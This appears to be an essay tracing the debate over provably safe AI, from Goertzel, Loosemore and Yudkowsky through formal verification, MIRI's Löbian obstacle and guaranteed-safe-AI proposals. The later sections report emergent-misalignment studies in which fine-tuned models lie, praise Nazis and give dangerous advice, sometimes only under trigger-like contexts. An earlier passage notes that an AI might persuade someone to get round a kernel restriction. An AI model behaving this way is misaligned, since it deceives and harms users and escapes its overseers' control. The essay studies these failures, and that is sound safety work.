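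Goertzel conjectured that such an AI would provably keep its architecture while pursuing its goal, if the Goal Evaluator does its job and nobody tampers with the hardware. He got partway through a proof, and by 26 March had some theorems he called "pretty weak". The condition about the Goal Evaluator is also a large one, because if the evaluator needs general intelligence to judge possible futures, something has to keep its goals fixed as well. Goertzel hoped to end this regress with a simpler evaluator, essentially a large simulation engine. After questions from the AI researcher Abram Demski, he revised the design so that the Searcher would learn faster approximations to the evaluator's judgements.

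Mike Tintner objected on another mailing list that a general intelligence must be able to overturn its goals, as people do in a religious conversion. Loosemore had held a similar view in August 2005. Goertzel replied with the example of a man whose one aim in life is to do what an alien god on a mountain wants. If the god asks for new science and art, the man can be extremely creative without ever wavering in his aim.

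Goertzel thought the really hard problem was updating the goal as the world changes while preserving its spirit, which is subjective. So alongside provable Friendliness he proposed a more modest aim, "predictably beneficial" AGI, where the prediction is statistical and depends on what people know at the time. One idea was to give the AI a second objective of keeping its success at the main goal simple to estimate. Such an AI would steer away from the kind of complexity that worried Loosemore, although Goertzel had not shown that a powerful one could do so and still be useful.

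The narrower theorem is less open to Loosemore's objection, since unpredictable effects on the world no longer count against it, but it also promises much less than the phrase "provably Friendly" suggests. In 2012 Loosemore still objected that SIAI assumed a goal mechanism, the utility function, that existed only in theory. He said it was quite likely to be too unstable for an AI that used it to reach human-level intelligence. If he was right, Yudkowsky's theorem could be true of machines that nobody would ever succeed in making intelligent.

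### Trial and error

Wilson also criticised the experiments that Loosemore wanted in place of proofs. On 24 October, he said that testing different motivational systems in small virtual worlds "does not appear unreasonable", and compared it to work Goertzel had favoured. But he considered the plan wildly unsafe. He wrote that nobody could find a stable, Friendly motivational system by trial and error, and that the attempt would "probably get everyone killed". He also thought that research on human biases was strong evidence against starting from a human-like mind.

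The danger depends on what the experiments contain. Loosemore had proposed small cognitive systems, which would presumably be too weak to hurt anyone. Wilson also worried about generalising from them. A motivational system might stay stable in a thousand toy worlds but fail in a mind that understands it is in a test, and researchers could not repeat that experiment many times. Loosemore replied that Wilson had never come close to trying his approach, and that SIAI had no workable theory either, only "armchair speculation". Wilson answered that he had built small prototypes of several architectures. He admitted that he had no theory of Friendly AI, but said that formal theories take years and that he could see SIAI making progress.

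The two men also argued about whether the plan was new. Wilson listed researchers who had spent two decades building systems out of many interacting local mechanisms, among them John Holland, whose classifier systems evolve their own rules. Loosemore challenged him to name one case in which anyone had systematically varied the local mechanisms of complete AGI systems in search of stability. Wilson named Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that modified itself while Lenat tried out hundreds of hand-written heuristics and many structural changes. Eurisko was not a complete AGI, so it doesn't quite meet Loosemore's standard. But as Wilson pointed out, nobody had built a complete AGI, and that standard would have disqualified every project in the field, including Loosemore's.

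Loosemore wanted software that would let someone who was not a hacker produce 100 designs of cognitive systems, give them the same data, and compare their internal dynamics, all within a week. Wilson thought this was unrealistic because people can only invent and enter new designs so fast. A hundred designs made in a week would have to be either very simple, making the search so coarse that it could easily miss whatever works, or very similar, so that exploring the enormous space of possibilities would be very slow. The plan might succeed if researchers already had all the essential modules of a mind and only needed to find how to connect them, but then making the modules would be most of the hard work.

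### Designing for emergence

Goertzel agreed with Loosemore that it is very difficult to construct low-level mechanisms that produce the high-level behaviour a designer wants, but he disagreed about what to do. In *A System-Theoretic Analysis of Focused Cognition*, Goertzel (2006) expected any advanced mind with limited computing resources to be complex, whether or not evolution produced it. But he thought designers could choose and tune the mechanisms with the right emergent behaviour in mind, and he was trying to do this in his own system, Novamente. He hoped that a sense of self and a moving focus of attention would emerge from a cycle in which the system combines ideas and then looks for simple explanations of the results, though he noted that nobody had yet observed this in experiments.

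Loosemore doubted that designers would ever find the missing ingredient by tuning. Another member of the AGI mailing list, in *Richard Loosemore is at it again*, accused him of spreading "Fear, Uncertainty, and Doubt" about Novamente and other conventional designs. According to this critic, Loosemore held that nobody can understand a system with memory, adaptation, non-linearity and distinct individuals of the same type, or design one to behave as desired. That would be a very strong claim, since the computers that share the internet arguably have all four features and engineers designed them to deliver data. Loosemore himself conceded that no fixed set of features always produces complexity, which is easier to defend but gives designers less guidance.

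The blogger who discussed Loosemore's workshop paper in 2008 distinguished two kinds of unpredictability. Any given formal system is unable to prove some mathematical facts, while other answers can be found only by running the full calculation. The blogger thought the second kind mattered more for AI but gave no reason to abandon a logical approach, because designers would not need a planning program if they could predict its answer from its rules. The blogger partly agreed with Loosemore, because hard problems force designers to approximate, and good approximations seldom follow from the statement of the problem. The blogger suggested that mathematics might define the overall task and handle narrow programs, while general intelligence would need experiment.

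A less patient commenter compared Loosemore's thesis to the news that perpetual motion is impossible. The commenter said people had known since Turing that nobody can predict in general what a program will do from its text, and added that programmers could sometimes prove a subroutine correct but never a whole system, yet still wrote software that worked.

Loosemore answered that he was criticising the usual way of working, in which designers start with something that succeeds in narrow circumstances and then extend it, and was not talking about incomputability. The commenter's remark is quite a strong defence of ordinary engineering, but it doesn't help Yudkowsky much, because he wanted more than software that usually works. If nobody can prove a whole system correct, Loosemore's conclusion about guarantees follows without any theory of complex systems.

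### Loosemore's removal from SL4

Yudkowsky banned Loosemore from SL4 in August 2006, after a quarrel about what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Many people commit it by judging that a woman called Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In May, Loosemore (2006) had challenged Yudkowsky's account of the fallacy in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*. He suggested that people take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, which would be a sensible reading in ordinary conversation. Yudkowsky replied on 25 August that researchers had refuted this explanation long ago and that Loosemore did not know the field. Loosemore later said that Yudkowsky banned him just after he offered to let an outside expert settle the dispute, and that the announcement of the ban took his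 words out of context. Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran the institute, said that dishonest messages had led to the ban, but Loosemore denied any dishonesty.

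## Does the objection hold?

Loosemore's conclusion about guarantees depends on two claims, that unpredictable overall behaviour rules out proving even one chosen property and that working AI systems are complex in his sense. The first is false as a general claim, as his favourite example, the Game of Life, shows.

### One property of an unpredictable system

Conway and others showed that streams of gliders can carry signals, and that Life patterns can process those signals much as a computer's circuits do. A large enough pattern can therefore run any program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. So no algorithm can determine, for every starting pattern in Life, whether that pattern will eventually die out.

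The blinker is much easier. It is a row of three live cells on an otherwise empty grid that turns into a column and back. Only the three live cells and the twelve around them matter at the first step. Two of the twelve come alive to form the column, and the other ten stay dead because they have only one or two live neighbours. A column is a row turned on its side, and the rules treat all four directions alike, so the next step restores the row. Since each grid depends only on the one before it, the blinker repeats every two steps forever.

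The proof relies on the rest of the grid being empty. A glider that hits the blinker can destroy it. With even one extra live cell directly above the middle of the row, the four cells go through a series of shapes and settle into four separate blinkers.

Gershenson (2024), in *Complexity, Artificial Life, and Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar point about complex systems generally. Interactions within these systems produce new information, so in theory there is no shortcut to predicting their future. But researchers can explore the possibilities of one particular context exhaustively, or at least systematically, and then predict what the system will do there. That knowledge may become obsolete if the problem changes. This is a serious limitation for Yudkowsky's project, because an AI that rewrites itself and acts on the world keeps changing the problem.

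### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice published a far more general version of Turing's result in 1953. He proved that if a property depends only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

Suppose an algorithm could always tell whether a program ever outputs the number 7. We could then find out whether any program M stops by writing a new program that runs M, discards its output and then outputs 7. The new program outputs 7 exactly when M stops, so the algorithm would solve the problem that Turing had shown to be unsolvable. The same argument works for other properties.

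Rice's theorem gives Loosemore less support than it seems to. It applies to "stays Friendly", which is a property of behaviour, but it only rules out a method that gives the right answer for every program. A designer can instead write one program together with a proof, and refuse to run anything that lacks one. For example, anyone can prove that a program consisting of the single instruction "output 8" never outputs 7. Under this policy, the designer will reject some programs that are safe but that nobody knows how to prove safe.

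### What verified software guarantees

People have used this policy on real software. seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. In 2009 its developers announced a proof that its C code does what its specification requires. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. The developers assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct.

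Language models have made such proofs much less work. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) pointed out that it hardly matters if a model writes nonsense, because a small proof checker will reject it and make the model try again. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Unlike seL4, these were ordinary libraries that nobody had designed with a proof in mind, although Claude did patch some bugs in them.

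The proofs cover 239 test programs that call the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For any input under 64 MB, each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Anthropic said the work took a few weeks. The guarantee holds within a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V chip with a fixed memory budget. It does not rule out other bugs, so a library could return the wrong answer every time and still satisfy the theorem.

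Most people run these libraries on other hardware, as Anthropic acknowledged. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof for the more common x86 chips, where the proof was much harder. One routine for comparing two strings of text takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V version and 316 in the x86 version. Leip's theorem assumes one specific processor, an operating system that never refuses certain requests for memory, and no interference from outside. The last condition is the same kind of assumption as the empty grid around the blinker.

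Such assumptions sometimes fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports that running many test inputs through a verified version of the compression library zlib exposed a buffer overflow. The overflow was in the runtime of Lean, the language of the proof, and the proof didn't cover the runtime. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argued in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to deciding what to prove and how to model the system. They work for a verification company, so they have a commercial interest in the point, but Yudkowsky's green button illustrated the same problem in 2005.

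Loosemore's best reply is that all this software, like the airliner, is complicated rather than complex, and that a system simple enough for such proofs may not be intelligent. His story of the concept-builders illustrates this with a tidy design that fails because it lacks the untidy 1%. seL4 and zlib are not evidence against this reply.

Engineers can partly get around the problem by proving something about a simple component that restricts a complex one. The seL4 developers later proved that the kernel prevents a program from changing memory it has no permission to change. The proof required no facts about the program, so it holds even if the program is as complex as the systems Loosemore had in mind. But Friendliness is mostly not a restriction of this kind. A kernel can stop an AI from overwriting a file, but it can't make the AI want to help anybody, and the AI might still persuade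 someone with access to overwrite the file for it. Wilson's plan to keep the AI's targets within bounds would need a proof about the part of the AI that determines what it wants.

### The Löbian obstacle and MIRI's change of course

SIAI, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked on that proof and ran into a different difficulty. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

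Consider an agent that takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal theory $T$, that the action serves its goal. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It cannot list the successor's future decisions in advance, so it has to reason in general terms: the successor will act only on what it has proved, and what it proves is true. For the second half, the agent needs $T$ to prove

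$$\Box_T\,\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$$

for every relevant statement $\varphi$, where $\Box_T\,\varphi$ means "$\varphi$ has a proof in $T$". Martin Löb had shown in 1955 that if $T$ proves this for some $\varphi$, then $T$ already proves $\varphi$ itself. So if the agent could trust all of its successor's proofs, it could also prove that 0 = 1. It can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory, but that successor would then need a still weaker one for its own successor, and so on until the theories were too weak to be useful.

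The obstacle comes from self-reference, not complexity, and would affect even a very simple agent whose every move people could predict. MIRI's researchers found partial remedies, such as a logic that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities, and gets these right to within an arbitrarily small error. In the comments under a post about this work, Loosemore pointed a critic to his papers on complex systems, although the problem he had predicted was different from the one the mathematicians faced.

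The programme never produced a proof that applied to a working AI. In December 2020, Malo Bourgon of MIRI reported that the newer research directions it had pursued since 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024, Bourgon, by then its chief executive, announced that MIRI would put policy and communication ahead of technical research, because such research was very unlikely to succeed in time. One of Yudkowsky's reasons for pessimism in 2022 was that nobody knew what was going on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices" of modern AI. That is much closer to Loosemore's view than anything Yudkowsky wrote in 2005. But Yudkowsky was criticising how companies had chosen to build AI, while Loosemore thought any working intelligence would be inscrutable.

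### Guaranteed safe AI

Other researchers took up the search for guarantees. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a scheme with three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

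The result could be a bound on the probability of some harm rather than a guarantee against it. In some versions, the verifier checks the AI's proposed plan, and nobody has to understand how the AI came up with it. This mostly avoids Loosemore's objection to proofs about minds. But it moves the difficulty to modeling the world, which includes people, markets and living cells and is about as complex, in his sense, as any system.

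Andrew Dickson criticized the scheme on this point in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has models or measurements of the physical world good enough to turn proofs into strong guarantees about it. For example, a proof about what a DNA sequence will do in a human body would need a far better model of the body than biologists have. Recent advances in software verification help mainly with the scheme's third part, the verifier. So does VeriBench, a benchmark announced in the newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods?* (2025), which asks language models to turn Python programs into Lean code with tests, theorems and proofs. Both deal with programs whose surroundings people can describe precisely. People can't describe a general AI's surroundings as precisely, and nobody has published a proof of this kind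 for one.

### Signs of complexity in trained networks

If working AI systems turned out not to be complex, Loosemore's objection would lose most of its force regardless of what proofs can do. Today's leading systems are neural networks with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training repeats one simple step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $L$ measures how badly the network predicts its training text, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The rule contains no terms for grammar, arithmetic or manners. Developers find out what a network can do largely by testing it.

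Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, by training it further on a small set of new examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes these as about 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security hole. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley's team discovered this behavior by accident and called it "emergent misalignment".

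The headline figure from Betley's team was 20% misaligned answers on eight questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the team chose those eight afterwards because the answers were interesting, and that the rate on 48 questions fixed in advance was 6%. The newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time, according to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026).

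Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and again found emergent misalignment. They also tried 12 open models, comparing each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two showed the effect in both of their training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a drop in alignment in all four of the large models it covers, which is consistent with larger models being more susceptible. But other teams have produced emergent misalignment in models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, often by training on bad advice instead of bad code, so size is not the whole explanation.

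Emergent misalignment also appeared late in training. In five of the seven open-model training runs where it occurred, Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid it by stopping early while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. They concluded that it was an avoidable artefact of training for too long. This would make it less alarming, but they found the safe stopping points by testing saved copies of each model.

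In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues showed how such tests can mislead. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they told it to format its answers as a Python string, which resembles the training examples, the rate rose to 25%. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

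Wang and colleagues had reported that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore alignment, but Dubiński and colleagues found that some models still misbehaved after 10,000 if the question contained hints of code. For some questions, adding more insecure code made the misalignment less frequent. These results are a strong example of a system whose overall behaviour people discover by running it. They also make Loosemore's hope of gaining confidence through experiments look weaker.

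### What researchers can predict

However, some of this behaviour is predictable. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close a model's internal representation of a test question was, before the harmful training, to its average representation of the harmful training examples. The closer the question was to that average, the more "evil" the answers were after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 settings. This figure comes from the layer of each network that predicted best, so it somewhat overstates how well the method predicts. A related method in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), accounted for between 20% and 50% of the variation in alignment scores.

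Scaling laws predict a different kind of quantity. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models in 2022 and fitted a formula for the error $L$ of a model with $N$ parameters after training on $D$ tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Doubling the number of parameters shrinks the second term by about a fifth. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 1.94. Companies can therefore estimate the error of a huge model from much smaller ones before they pay to train it.

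These results are a bigger problem for a loose version of Loosemore's view, that nobody can foresee anything about a complex system as a whole, than for what he actually claimed. Hoffmann's team fitted the numbers in the formula to experiments rather than deriving them from the training rule, just as people learned that gliders move diagonally by watching them. The formula also does not predict that a model trained on insecure code will praise Nazis.

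Interpretability research comes closer to a derivation, because it looks for the mechanisms inside a trained network. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small network that had learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. They found that it converted the numbers into sines and cosines and combined them with standard trigonometric identities. The researchers could explain the network's global behaviour from its parts, at least after training had produced them.

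Mechanisms are much harder to recover in large models. Wang and colleagues compared a model's internal activity before and after the harmful training and found a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controlled emergent misalignment and could predict it. Li and colleagues dispute that one general mechanism is at work. In one model, they extracted a direction of internal activity associated with misalignment from a version trained on insecure code, but removing it from a version trained on bad medical advice increased misalignment. They also rewrote training examples from advice into code, or from code into advice, without changing the content, and emergent misalignment fell by about half on average. Researchers can clearly recover some mechanisms, but what they learn from one dataset may not apply to another.

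Loosemore's forecast was less accurate than his description. He expected AI research to remain stuck if it ignored complexity, and he thought the best hope was to stay close to human cognition. Companies instead took a fairly simple kind of network, made it much larger, and trained it with much more data and computing power. The systems learned from an enormous amount of human writing, but nobody copied the mechanisms of the human mind. These systems can now write proofs about compiled software that would once have taken experts years. Gradient descent, the training step above, searches Loosemore's catalogue of possible mechanisms far faster than checking them in order would, and it doesn't require anyone to understand what it finds.

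Loosemore was more nearly right about the relation between the parts and the whole. He had told the SL4 mailing list that the jump from Bayesian behaviour in the whole to Bayesian mechanisms in the parts was "simply not warranted", and language models have since succeeded without such mechanisms. Training rewards them for assigning accurate probabilities to the next word, which is essentially the standard of good belief that Yudkowsky recommended, but nobody builds them out of small Bayesian reasoners.
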